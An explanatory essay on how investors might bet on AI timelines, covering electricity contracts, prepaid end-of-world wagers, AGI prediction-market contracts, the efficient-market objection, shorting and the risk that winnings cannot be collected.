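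*Long-term supply contracts* let large companies buy electricity years in advance. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy power for 20 years from a reactor at Three Mile Island that its owner, Constellation, plans to restart. If such a contract fixes the price, the buyer benefits when electricity becomes more expensive, and the plant's owner gives up that gain for a steady income. Few bettors could sign one, because the seller wants a customer who will still be able to pay in two decades.

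*A site with a grid connection* can be worth more than the electricity itself. One megawatt can run about 770 H100s. At the October rent, with 70% of hours rented out, those chips earn about $13 million a year and use about $700,000 of electricity. A company that has bought the chips but can't connect them loses that income while about $31 million of hardware ages. Investors therefore became interested in cryptocurrency miners such as Cipher Mining, which already had large connections. Land without a firm connection agreement is worth much less.

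Electricity supply is slow to respond to demand. A company can build a data centre in a year or two, but a gas plant may take four years or more if turbines are back-ordered, and a major transmission line can take a decade. If AI demand jumps, prices can stay high until new supply arrives. If demand disappoints after the new plants open, they keep running and prices fall.

Politicians may intervene before then, because electricity bills affect nearly every voter, which makes high power prices an easier target than high chip rents. In January 2026, the White House and governors in PJM's region called for the price cap to cover two more auctions, and for technology companies to pay for new power plants. Texas passed a law in 2025 that lets its grid operator cut off large new data centres in an emergency. Governments could also stop approving such data centres, which would leave more power for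 everyone else and lower its price.

### Early AI or more construction

Limits on new data centres would hurt investors who own electricity forwards but help those who own chips that are already running.

| What happens | Rent of existing chips | Power prices and connected sites |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over skilled work before supply catches up | Rises | Rise if companies keep building |
| Companies keep building but demand disappoints | Falls | Stay high until construction stops |
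| Governments limit new data centres | Rises | Power falls, while sites with permits gain |
| Software improves but demand is inelastic | Falls | Fall |

Chip rents are the more direct bet on early AI because they respond to the value of the work chips can do now. But exchange-traded contracts with fixed dates extend only about a year ahead. Someone who expects transformative AI in 2029 therefore has to own chips, which may be nearly worn out by then, or find a counterparty for a long-dated swap.

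Investments in power and grid-connected sites pay off if data center construction continues, whether or not transformative AI arrives. They also lose less if AI disappoints, because factories and households can use the same electricity. But if better software alone suddenly speeds up AI research, transformative AI could arrive before anyone builds the next power plant, and with little change in the price of electricity.

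## Prepaid wagers and event contracts on AI dates

Someone who buys electricity or chips can be right about when AI will arrive and still lose money, because AI may arrive without raising the price of either. A wager avoids this problem because its outcome depends on the event itself. Two people agree on what would count as the arrival of advanced AI, or as a catastrophe caused by it, and on a date and a payment.

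Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect if they win. In January 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who expects AI to destroy humanity, avoided this problem in their bet by having Caplan, the optimist, pay first.

### The bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky

Caplan (2017) published the terms of his prepaid bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI outside human control ends the world before January 1, 2030. Because Caplan paid first, Yudkowsky can spend the $100 before the world ends if he is right.

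The bet defines the end of the world strictly. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky would owe the money even after an AI takeover that killed nearly everyone. Caplan also wins if someone deliberately uses an AI under their control to destroy the world. If Yudkowsky dies first, his main heir takes on the debt only if the inheritance is worth more than $200.

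In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would have to repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. The bet is indeed a loan that the borrower doesn't have to repay if the world ends, so one can calculate when it is worth taking.

Suppose a borrower receives $1 now and repays k dollars after T years, in today's money, if humanity survives. If the probability of disaster is p, the expected repayment is (1 − p) × k. A loan at a real interest rate r would grow to (1 + r)^T. If the borrower had to repay that loan whatever happened, the bet would be cheaper on average when

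p > 1 − (1 + r)^T / k.

Here k is 2 and T is about 13. At a real rate of 2%, the ordinary debt would grow to $1.29 per dollar borrowed, so the break-even probability is 35%. At 5%, it would grow to $1.89, and the break-even probability is 6%.

Sumner's mortgage shows the flaw in this comparison. If everyone dies, neither the bet nor a bank loan gets repaid, so p doesn't affect which is better. The bet is better only if its interest rate is lower. Repaying double after 13 years works out at 5.5% a year after inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed at a real rate of 5%, a bank loan would have been better for him even if he was certain of doom.

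The formula can still help someone decide whether to borrow at all. Here, r is the real return that would persuade the borrower to put off spending if survival were certain. Someone who would put off spending for 2% a year should take Caplan's money if they put the risk of disaster above 35% and can't borrow more cheaply elsewhere.

The risk of extinction doesn't affect Caplan's decision either, because any other investment would be just as useless to him if everyone died. He described the wager as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, and said he would have accepted the same odds on the end of the world from any cause. He should worry that humanity will survive and Yudkowsky won't pay. For the bet to be worthwhile, the chance of repayment if humanity survives must be at least 65% if he could otherwise earn 2%, or 94% if he could earn 5%.

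The bet is therefore poor evidence of what either man believed. Yudkowsky wrote that it did not necessarily reflect a firm view, and joked that he was exploiting Caplan's winning streak to save the world. Caplan had kept winning his bets, while Yudkowsky had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on the US presidential election.

Another commenter described paying Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 in return for a promise of $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone created a superintelligent AI that was not aligned with human values and the world survived. Yudkowsky owes the money only if such an AI arrives, so the bet is about what the AI would do, not when it will arrive.

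### Larger stakes and shorter terms

In 2024, Vasco Grilo, a donor to animal welfare charities, made a much larger bet of this kind with Greg Colbourn, who thought AI might well kill everyone within a few years. In *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*, Grilo (2024) put the annual risk of human extinction at one in ten million. He gave €10,000 to PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, Colbourn must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, to Grilo or a charity of Grilo's choice in January 2028.

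Caplan then made a second bet, with Colbourn (Caplan 2026, *Another End-of-the-World Bet*). He paid Colbourn $250, and Colbourn owes him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. None of the three bets has come due yet.

| Optimist and pessimist | Paid first | Owed if humanity survives | Term in years | Real interest rate | Break-even p at r = 2% | Break-even p at r = 5% |
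|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 13 | 5.5% | 35% | 6% |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.7 | 21% | 46% | 40% |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | under 4 | over 19% | over 46% | over 39% |

Colbourn thought there was about a 50% chance that he would never have to repay Grilo, so by his own estimate the bet was slightly better than not borrowing. The commenter Zach Stein-Perlman replied that it was still a bad deal because Colbourn could borrow €10,000 elsewhere, give it to PauseAI and repay about €15,000 four years later.

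Colbourn answered that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income. He could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10% interest, but the rate could rise above 15% and he might lose his collateral. Even at 15%, a €10,000 loan would grow to only about €16,700 by January 2028, so the bet was an expensive way to borrow. He accepted it mainly to show publicly how seriously he took the risk, and he thought PauseAI could do far more good with the money in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028.

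He also hoped that his investments would more than double if humanity survived. To that extent he was betting on high returns rather than on doom. In the fast transition, a borrower who puts the money into AI shares might easily repay twice the sum, and the lender can't make a margin call in the meantime. In the crash-first scenario, the same borrower could owe €20,000 on the repayment date and have shares worth €5,000.

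For the optimist, these bets are unsecured loans. Grilo calculated that he needed to receive at least 60% of the promised amount to match the real return of about 5% a year he could expect on shares, and he expected to receive 90%. Someone who expects the world to end has little reason to save for the repayment, and might prefer to spend everything on preventing the disaster.

Collateral would protect the lender, but it can defeat the purpose of the bet. A pessimist who locks up €20,000 to receive €10,000 has €10,000 less to spend before the disaster. A commenter on Grilo's post made this objection and said Colbourn would do better to donate his own money directly. A house is better collateral because the borrower can keep living in it. But someone who had consulted a lawyer told Colbourn that a court would not enforce such a contract.

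Colbourn had offered bets of up to $250,000 on X for nearly a year and attracted one taker, for about $30. After Grilo publicised their agreement, several optimists wanted to bet against Colbourn, one of them for a six-figure sum, but it was difficult to guarantee that he would pay.

Bets on economic change don't need prepayment, because the winner should still be around to collect. Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a bet with a $5,000 stake. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, wins if the world economy changes dramatically, for better or worse, by the end of 2044. Caplan, who would have to pay, also decides whether this has plausibly happened. In August 2026, the economist Benjamin Moll and the philosopher William MacAskill agreed on a bet about economic growth. If MacAskill wins, $40,000 goes to a charity. They put no money in escrow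 and rely on each other's reputation.

Grilo has also bet the forecaster David Manheim $2,000 that US unemployment in 2027 will be below 8%. A bet on an official statistic leaves less room for dispute than a bet on the end of the world, but unemployment could rise above 8% in an ordinary recession, or stay below it while AI transforms the economy.

### Contracts on an announcement of AGI

In a prediction market, bettors rely on an exchange, rather than an acquaintance, to pay them. Both sides of a yes-or-no contract pay in full at the start. If Yes costs 73 cents, No costs about 27 cents, and the exchange holds the dollar until it can pay the winner. This removes most of the risk that the loser won't pay, but neither side can use the money in the meantime.

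No exchange can offer a useful contract on human extinction, because the winners couldn't collect. The main AI contracts instead concern announcements of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In June 2026, Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, a listing of a Kalshi contract in a cryptocurrency wallet, gave these prices:

| A company announces AGI before | Price of Yes |
|---|---|
| January 1, 2029 | 64 cents |
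| January 1, 2030 | 71 cents |
| January 1, 2031 | 73 cents |

A narrower contract pays only if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* has listed it at 15 cents for an announcement before 2027, 26 cents for one before 2028 and 44 cents for one before 2030.

Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency, has its own contract on whether OpenAI will announce AGI by December 31, 2026. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, which compares the rules of prediction markets, put the price at 12 cents in early June. The previous year's version had 1,000 traders, and Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI in 2025* records its last trades at 0.1 cents for Yes.

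The exchanges settle these questions differently. Kalshi checks the company's own statements and a list of news organisations. Since November 2024, its rules have allowed it to divide the money fairly if it can't determine the outcome. On Polymarket, an approved user proposes an answer, which stands unless someone puts up a deposit to dispute it. Holders of the cryptocurrency UMA vote on contested answers. The rules for the OpenAI question accept a statement by an official representative or a consensus of credible reporting, but ClearMarket points out that they don't specify which prevails if the two conflict. If an OpenAI executive remarked in an interview that the company had more or less built AGI, traders could argue about it for weeks.

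Kalshi has also written contracts on technical milestones. One pays if a team wins either of two prizes for AI in the International Mathematical Olympiad, and another pays if a model reaches a given Elo rating, a score based on comparisons with other models. Both are easier to settle than a contract on an AGI announcement. But they cover narrower achievements, and a company with an AI that could win a prize might never enter.

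### Why 73 cents is not a 73% chance

Kalshi's contract implies a 73% chance that a company will announce AGI before 2031, which is different from the chance of AGI by then. An announcement of "AGI-level" or "near-AGI" technology doesn't count, even if the system can do everyone's job. The rules also don't require the claim to be true. A private company qualifies if it verifiably exists and at least two of the listed news organisations have covered its finances or business, so a start-up seeking publicity could settle the contract with a false claim.

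Suppose a trader sees a 40% chance of transformative AI before 2031. The trader thinks that some company would announce AGI in 90% of the cases where it arrives, and in 60% of the cases where it doesn't. The contract then pays with a probability of

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 72%,

almost exactly the market price. If the trader put the chance of transformative AI at only 20%, a 69% chance of a premature announcement would justify the same 73 cents.

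Tying up money in a contract also makes its price a less precise guide to traders' estimates. In June 2026, a buyer of No had to wait four and a half years to collect. If safe lending earns 4.9% a year, the 27 cents paid for No would grow to 33.5 cents over that period, so buying No makes sense only if the buyer thinks the chance of an announcement is below 66.5%. A buyer of Yes may be paid sooner. If the average wait for a winning contract is a year and a half, buying Yes makes sense above about 78%. Traders whose estimates lie between 66.5% and 78% have no reason to buy either side, so they don't affect the price. Kalshi has at times paid interest on open positions, which narrows this range, while trading fees widen it.

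Differences between the prices are even less reliable. The prices for 2030 and 2031 imply only a 2% chance that the first announcement comes during 2030. A trader who thinks the chance is 5% could buy Yes for 2031 and No for 2030, but would have to pay $1.02 and might not get most of it back until January 2030. The lost interest could easily exceed the expected gain.

Kalshi built an AI agent partly to find problems in its contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Kalshi Creates AI Agent to Smooth Prediction Market Contracts*. Better wording would make disputes rarer, but a contract on an announcement still wouldn't measure AI's effect on the economy.

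### How much a bettor can stake

With a well-written wager, the bettor doesn't have to predict how AI will affect inflation, profits or the supply of chips. The wager also settles on a known date, regardless of the stock market. A $100 wager is enough for someone who mainly wants to put a forecast on record.

Someone who wants to turn $100,000 into a fortune will have trouble finding people to take the other side of the bet. By June 2026, 504 people had traded Polymarket's contract on whether OpenAI would announce AGI by the end of the year, according to Struct's *OpenAI announces it has achieved AGI before 2027*. Their trades totaled $78,000, less than a single $100,000 order, and only about $9,100 was available to trade against.

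Prediction markets can attract more money when they resolve soon. In December 2025, The Information reported that bets on OpenAI's latest model release had reached nearly $10 million. Six months later, the total for the AGI contract was less than a hundredth of that. Bets on a model release settle within weeks, so traders can use the money for the next bet.

Exchanges also watch large positions. In 2023, Kalshi limited positions to $25,000 in many contracts meant for the general public. In November 2024 it switched to accountability levels, and a trader who exceeds one may have to explain the position and stop adding to it. Kalshi set the level at $25,000 per member for a contract on whether a leading AI company will pause development for safety reasons, and at 25,000 contracts for the mathematics prizes. If the 25,000-contract level applied to the AGI contract at 73 cents, a bettor could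 spend $18,250 before reaching it, and would profit by $6,750 if a company announced AGI in time.

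## The efficient-market objection

Anyone who thinks investors underrate AI has to explain why those with more money and better information haven't already corrected prices. The efficient-market hypothesis implies that they have. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) defines its semi-strong form as the claim that prices fully reflect all public information. If so, nobody can expect to profit reliably from published benchmark scores or forecasts. The hypothesis allows prices to be wrong. Chow and colleagues think any asset's current price almost certainly is, but that nobody knows whether it is too high or too low.

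In autumn 2021, investors bought a 50-year inflation-linked British bond at a real yield of −2.4%, which means losing about 70% of their purchasing power by the time it matures. In their bond proposal, Chow and colleagues argue that either such investors are right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or the investors are badly wrong and anyone who knows better can make a fortune. Chow and colleagues lean towards the first answer.

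Two famous cases suggest that investors have foresight. After the United States announced its hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, shares in lithium producers rose 461%, and the economist Armen Alchian inferred that the bomb contained lithium, a fact that was still secret. When the space shuttle Challenger exploded, traders seem to have identified the company responsible before any official finding. But these cases are famous because the traders were right, and guessing who makes a part is easier than forecasting a technology's effect on interest rates.

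People disagree about whether investors reacted late to Covid. Shares began to crash on February 20, 2020, a few days after some members of online forums had bought options that would pay off in a crash. In the discussion of the proposal *AGI and the EMH*, one commenter first thought that investors had reacted late, but then found that February 21 was the first day at least three countries besides China each reported ten or more new cases. On that evidence, investors were late by days at most.

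### Money that arrives too late

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues that investors may see transformative AI coming and still not bet on it. For example, suppose a machine will pay its owner $100 the day after transformative AI arrives, when everyone is either dead or so rich that money hardly matters. The money will be of no use to the owner, so nobody should buy the machine the day before the payout, and by the same reasoning it is worthless today, even if everyone knows the date.

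An investor who expects that the world may end soon should spend more now. Suppose someone has $5 million to spend over 50 years and learns of a 50% chance that the world will end in five years. If savings earn no interest and each doubling of spending adds the same satisfaction, the best plan is to raise spending from $100,000 a year to about $182,000 for the first five years. That takes about $410,000 out of the capital markets. Jakob puts the world's balance sheets at $500 trillion or more, so it would take about 12 million such people to withdraw 1% of that. A few well-informed investors therefore can't move interest rates by spending more.

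Yudkowsky made a similar argument in the discussion of the proposal. Traders move a price early because they expect to be paid once everyone agrees on what happened, but after an extinction nobody is left to agree. Low interest rates would then show only that traders don't expect most people to become convinced of doom within the next few years.

Chow and colleagues answer that the bet pays when other investors change their minds, which could happen well before transformative AI arrives. If AI first speeds up growth or puts many people out of work, traders will notice. This answer is strong if transformative AI arrives gradually. Chow and colleagues also argue that the objection would apply to every trade, because every trade depends on others eventually accepting the trader's view. This answer is weak, since an ordinary trade usually ends with an event that forces people to agree, such as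 a company's results. Jakob later added that many investors with short timelines expect to have some use for savings after transformative AI arrives, though this didn't change his view that interest rates are a poor guide to timelines.

The dispute therefore depends on how long investors will have between noticing that transformative AI is coming and losing any use for money. For example, the bond-fund put that paid six times its cost breaks even if the chance of a useful payout is 17%. For a bettor who sees a 30% chance of early AI, the put is worth buying if investors notice in time in 70% of those cases, which makes the chance of a useful payout 21%. If they notice in time in only 40% of them, the chance is 12%, and the put is a bad buy.

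### Traders without a forecast

Perhaps most traders have no opinion on AI timelines. An interest-rate trader at a hedge fund wrote in the same discussion that nobody in those markets talked about AI causing a surge in growth. According to this trader, bond prices rarely reflect events more than a year or two ahead, even well-known ones such as the Y2K computer problem. A reader of the proposal's appendix, which Chow and colleagues posted separately, argued that analysts earn money by finding shares that will rise, but nobody pays them to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% to help clients decide how much to spend.

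Chow and colleagues reply that some large investors did have a forecast. Cathie Wood, who runs the investment firm ARK, expected artificial general intelligence within 6 to 12 years and thought it could raise growth to 30–50% a year. Masayoshi Son raised $100 billion for SoftBank's Vision Fund on the premise that superintelligence would arrive by 2047.

Ignorance is an even less convincing explanation now, at least for shares. In February 2026, Citrini published an essay imagining an economy in 2028 in which AI had eliminated most white-collar income. Share prices fell after the essay spread online, though the timing doesn't prove that it caused the fall. On the Mercatus Center podcast, Halperin took the fall as a sign of how far ahead investors look.

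Even traders who have a forecast may be unable to act on it. The earlier short position of $100,000 in a 30-year bond loses about $1,500 in the first year if nothing changes, and gains about $57,000 if the yield jumps from 5% to 8%. If a trader thinks there is a 10% chance each year that investors will come to expect transformative AI and cause that jump, the expected gain in the first year is over $4,000. But there is an 81% chance that nothing happens for two years, and clients may withdraw their money before the third. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about traders who bet on doom, who would be fired if they were wrong and wouldn't live to benefit if they were right.

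The hedge-fund trader also expected the Federal Reserve to counter any surge in yields caused by hopes of distant growth. The surge would hurt the economy today, so the Fed would cut short-term rates and buy bonds until yields came down. Even traders with enough conviction may have too little money to move the market. A few saw the 2008 financial crisis coming and made fortunes, but their bets were too small to correct prices across the whole market.

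### Which prices are easiest to correct

*Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* proposes calling a market efficient for a person if nothing that person knows is useful for trading in it. By this standard, the same market can be efficient for someone who reads public forecasts and inefficient for an engineer at an AI lab, although the law may bar the engineer from trading on what they know.

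Treasury bonds are the hardest place for a bettor to profit from public information. Thousands of professionals can buy or short them cheaply, so a large mispricing would need an explanation, such as investors' short horizons or the Federal Reserve's influence on yields. A large mispricing is more plausible in long-dated index calls, which few people trade and which banks sell regardless of their views on AI.

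Mispricing is harder to correct in the shares of private labs, but that may not help the bettor. Pessimists usually can't short these shares, so the most optimistic buyers set the price. That price can be too high, as it was when the fund Destiny Tech100 traded at 20 times the value of its assets. In prediction markets, a bettor may well find a wrong price but can stake only a few thousand dollars on it.

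### The challenge to short the market

The economist Tyler Cowen has asked people who fear an AI catastrophe why they don't short the stock market. He sees shorting as a hedge, not a gamble, and is unimpressed by answers such as "I don't know when the world is going to end".

People who fear an AI disaster have a good answer to this objection, which is that they may expect shares to rise. If the danger comes from rich companies racing to build more powerful AI, profits could keep growing until shortly before the disaster. A short position helps only if AI causes prices to fall while money can still buy things, perhaps through a war over chips or a wave of AI-assisted attacks. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance of this happening between 4 and 20 years from now.

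Shorting an index fund makes money if the crash comes early. Assume that shares return 8% a year before the crash and that the proceeds of a $100,000 short sale earn 4%. If the market halves after four years, the short seller gains about $49,000. If it halves after 20 years, the short seller loses about $14,000 and, before the crash, has to post collateral against a paper loss of almost $250,000.

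Put options limit the loss but don't last long enough. With a volatility of 25%, an interest rate of 4% and a dividend yield of 1.3%, the Black-Scholes formula gives a price of about $550 for a one-year put on $100,000 of shares with a strike 30% below the market. If the market halves, the put pays $20,000. The put breaks even if the market has a 2.75% chance of halving each year, but a 10% chance spread over 16 years is only about 0.6% a year. Payouts from ordinary crashes would cover some of the cost. But the market could fall by 25% a year for three years, 58% in all, without any of the yearly puts paying anything at expiry.

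The VIX measures the S&P 500's implied volatility, which normally jumps in a crash. Funds that hold VIX futures tend to lose money in calm periods because they keep paying extra for later contracts. One of them, VIXM, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years, and the Covid crash only returned it to its price from about three and a half years earlier.

None of these covers a window of 4 to 20 years at a reasonable price. A worried investor can instead own fewer shares. This reduces the loss in any kind of crash and never expires, but it gives up part of the return if AI goes well.

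### Paying extra for insurance

AI shares can be expensive without anyone making a mistake. In Chen's model, introduced earlier, investors buy them as insurance against a jump in AI that cuts their own consumption by 25%. The jump multiplies AI companies' dividends by 3.2 but raises other companies' dividends by only 20%. With a 1% chance of a jump each year, the model's equations imply these returns:

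| | Year without a jump | Year of a jump | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI shares | 5.8% | 152% | 7.3% |
| Other shares | 9.7% | 32% | 9.9% |
| Safe lending | 10.4% | 10.4% | 10.4% |

The model's safe rate is unrealistically high, so the differences between returns matter more than their levels. AI shares earn about three percentage points less than safe lending on average, but people hold them because the shares do so well in the year when money is scarcest. This insurance is useless after an extinction, so if 20% of jumps cause one, the price of AI shares falls from 26.5 to 20.5 times their dividends.

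One result in the largely AI-written paper, about when households would try to block AI development, is wrong as stated, as acknowledged in its preface. The error doesn't affect the paper's analysis of share prices. A bigger weakness is that the paper has no direct evidence that investors buy AI shares as insurance. It cites the Nasdaq's gain of about 50% on the S&P 500 since 2015, but ordinary optimism about technology companies' profits would explain that gain equally well.

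A worker can still have good reason to buy such insurance. Suppose AI has a 5% chance of arriving this year and would cut the worker's spending from $80,000 to $60,000. Safe lending earns 4%. A fund of AI shares gains 200% if AI arrives and loses 8% otherwise, so its expected return is 2.4%, which is 1.6 percentage points less than safe lending.

Moving $8,000 of savings from safe lending to the fund leaves the worker $960 worse off if AI doesn't arrive and $15,680 better off if it does. The move loses $128 on average. But if the worker raises or cuts this year's spending by the amount gained or lost, and is as risk-averse as the household in Chen's model, the move is worth as much to them as a guaranteed $605.

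For someone who only wants to profit from mispricing, the chance of arrival must be above 5.8% for the same fund to beat safe lending. A bettor who correctly puts it at 5.5% when everyone else thinks it is 5% has found a real error but would still do better with safe lending.

### What past profits prove

Holders of AI assets made very large gains from 2023 to mid-2026. Nvidia was worth about $400 billion when the bond proposal appeared and passed $5 trillion in October 2025. Anthropic's share price rose about 28-fold between early 2024 and its listing. These gains do not prove that investors had underrated AI or that the winners knew better.

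To show that a price was wrong, one needs a theory of what it should have been. A test of market efficiency is also a test of that theory, so a failed test could mean that the market is inefficient or that the theory is wrong. The economist Eugene Fama described this *joint-hypothesis problem* in 1970. High returns on AI shares might mean that the shares had been too cheap, but the returns could also be a reward for the risk of a crash that didn't come, or good luck.

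A single boom can't easily settle whether the market mispriced AI shares. Suppose the chance of a boom is 10% if the shares are fairly priced and 30% if they are badly mispriced. Because a boom is three times as likely if they are badly mispriced, someone who initially put the chance of bad mispricing at 10% should raise it to only 25% after seeing a boom.

The winners are also easier to find than the losers. If 1,000 investors each bet heavily on one of 20 new technologies at random, and AI is the one that takes off, about 50 of them will appear to have foreseen it. How successful a bet looks also depends on when it is measured. Since the start of 2026, Situational Awareness had multiplied its investors' money more than fivefold by the end of June, but less than twofold by the end of July.

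A profit doesn't show that the bettor's timeline was right. Someone who bought Nvidia in 2023 because they expected AI to replace most workers by 2025 made a lot of money, even though their forecast was wrong.

The joint-hypothesis problem also weakens the case against short timelines. Low bond yields rule out an early arrival only if AI would raise yields. In a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, Maresca warned against reading yields as a forecast of AI. A commenter on *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argued that interest rates don't reveal investors' exact beliefs, but that low rates are still evidence that most investors don't expect AGI soon. Halperin now presents the argument as a simple check that rules out extreme growth, such as 30% a year. He thinks even 5% growth would be hard to detect in interest rates.

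### What AI companies' spending implies

Companies' investments reveal something about their expectations. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) report that the combined capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. Company forecasts and analysts' estimates put it at about $755 billion for 2026, and Wachter and Wachter expect $1,090 billion in 2027.

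They assume that companies add capital until another dollar of it just covers its cost. In their model, the amount of capital a company wants is proportional to its productivity, so they infer from the surge in spending that productivity has risen 2.7-fold. Investment rises by more than this at first because companies must add new capital as well as replace what wears out. For example, if a quarter of a company's capital wears out each year, it must invest $25 a year to maintain $100 of capital, but $195 to reach $270 in a single year.

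This first boom alone adds five percentage points to GDP by 2030. Wachter and Wachter then allow a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in each of two years. If both happen, the extra growth by 2030 is 58 points according to the abstract, or about 40 according to the introduction. They also use share prices to estimate the chance of further booms after 2030 at about 4% a year.

In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter explained that the 2.7 applies only to the AI sector. For the whole economy, the first boom would be about as large as the one information technology caused in the 1990s. She chose 50% because nobody knows the real chance. She acknowledged that companies could be investing by mistake, as telecommunications firms did when they laid too much fibre-optic cable.

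The estimates undermine both halves of the dilemma. In the model, expected growth eventually reaches about 7% a year, but the safe interest rate rises by only about half a percentage point because people save more when the future is uncertain. Long-term rates could therefore stay fairly low even if investors expected a great deal from AI. But if share prices already reflect a 4% chance of a boom each year, a bettor would have to think the chance is higher than that to consider shares mispriced.

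### Autumn 2026

Prominent forecasts and AI share prices moved in opposite directions in the autumn of 2026. The PHLX index of chip makers' shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*). The Next Web reported that the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% on November 5, which left it about 12% below its October record.

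Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues published their forecast that AI would probably be able to replace human researchers in 2027. Before the update, even the co-author with the shortest timeline had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. On November 20, the S&P 500 fell 3.7%, and on November 24 Aschenbrenner predicted superintelligence in 2028.

Bonds didn't follow the forecasts either. The 30-year Treasury yield fell by 0.43 percentage points from its October 5 peak to November 25, as the forecasts shortened. Someone who shorted a 30-year zero-coupon bond on October 5 would have lost about 13% by November 25.

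Investors may have been right or wrong to ignore the forecasters, but they may also have been worried about something other than when AI will arrive. Reuters attributed the fall on November 5 to doubts about financing and returns on AI spending, and to fears that the Democrats' midterm victory would slow the construction of data centres. Investors could have had all these worries without expecting AI to arrive late. Rents for Nvidia chips were still rising in late November, which is hard to explain if demand for AI was weakening. The rise is consistent with investors doubting that the companies paying for the data centres would get their money back.

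## Whether a winning bet could be collected and spent

A bettor can be right that investors underrated AI and still end up with nothing of value. The winnings are useful only if the market is open, the exchange lets the trade stand, whoever owes the money can pay it, the government lets the bettor keep it, and money still buys things worth having.

### Cancelled nickel trades and frozen Russian shares

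On March 4, 2022, days after Russia invaded Ukraine, nickel for delivery in three months closed at $28,919 a tonne on the London Metal Exchange. It closed just below $50,000 on the next trading day and reached $101,365 early on March 8. The exchange stopped nickel trading at 8:15 that morning, and at 12:05 it cancelled every nickel trade made that day, worth about $12 billion.

The High Court judgment *Elliott Associates L.P. v The London Metal Exchange* (Swift and Bright, 2023) describes how the exchange decided to cancel the trades. At that morning's prices, its members owed the clearing house another $19.75 billion of collateral by 9:00, and staff expected at least five members to default. Executives considered keeping the trades but calculating collateral from the previous day's price, which would have reduced the extra demand to $750 million. The head of the clearing house refused because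 this might have left it with too little collateral. The exchange's chief executive, who had already concluded that the price was no longer connected to the metal's value, cancelled the trades.

The hedge fund Elliott said this cost it $456 million in profits, and Jane Street put its loss at $15 million. Neither was a member of the exchange, but their contracts with members bound them to its rules, which let the exchange cancel trades when it considered this appropriate. Both lost in the High Court in 2023, and Elliott lost again in the Court of Appeal in 2024. The Supreme Court refused to hear the case in January 2025. Three other groups of traders then dropped their claims, according to the London Metal Exchange's *Judicial review*. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) fined the exchange £9.2 million for poor controls because its staff had switched off automatic price limits during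 the spike, but the fine did not compensate the traders for their lost profits.

Suppose a trader had bought a tonne at the March 4 close and sold it for $90,000 on March 8. The cancellation would have erased a profit of about $61,000 but left the trader owning the original contract. Nickel ended the month a little above $30,000, so that contract was worth only a few thousand dollars more than the trader had paid. A bettor on AI would face the same risk when selling into a sudden spike, but much less after prices had stayed high for weeks. US exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades after the flash crash of May 2010, because their prices were at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier.

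The London exchange later introduced a daily price limit of 15%, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). Under such a limit a price takes at least five trading days to double, so someone who wants to sell at the new price has to wait.

Foreign owners of Russian shares had to wait much longer. On February 28, 2022, Russia's central bank ordered brokers to stop selling securities on behalf of foreigners, and the Moscow Exchange closed its share market for almost a month. When it reopened, most foreigners still couldn't sell. Russian shares gained more than 40% in 2023, and the companies were still making money, but foreign owners couldn't turn that gain into cash.

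A war over Taiwan could also prevent a bettor from collecting. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, so a war could make existing chips scarce and more valuable while leaving a bettor unable to sell Taiwanese shares. Holding several assets in different countries reduces this risk.

### Who pays the owner of a call option

The Options Clearing Corporation (OCC) stands between the buyer and seller of every US exchange-traded option, so it still owes the buyer the money if the seller defaults. A commenter on *Tail SP 500 Call Options* pointed out that the OCC had kept paying through the 2008 financial crisis and Covid, and didn't consider a failure to pay the trade's biggest risk.

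The OCC deals with brokers and banks, which it calls clearing members. Each member posts margin to cover likely losses on its customers' positions and its own, and pays into a shared default fund. The fund held roughly $20 billion in the mid-2020s, and the OCC designs it to survive the failure of its two largest members in an extreme market. If a member defaults, the OCC covers the loss in this order:

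1. the margin of the member that defaulted
2. that member's contribution to the default fund
3. part of the OCC's own capital
4. the other members' contributions to the fund
5. further payments that it can demand from the surviving members

If all this is not enough, the OCC can terminate contracts, which would end a bettor's position early. The Federal Reserve can also lend to the OCC in an emergency.

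If the S&P 500 tripled in six months, from 7,297 to about 21,900, a December 2029 call with a strike of 10,000 would be worth at least $11,900 per unit of the index. That is $1.19 million per contract, for which the seller received about $44,800. A seller who also owned the shares in the index could easily pay, since the shares would have gained more than the call, but a seller without a hedge would face ruin.

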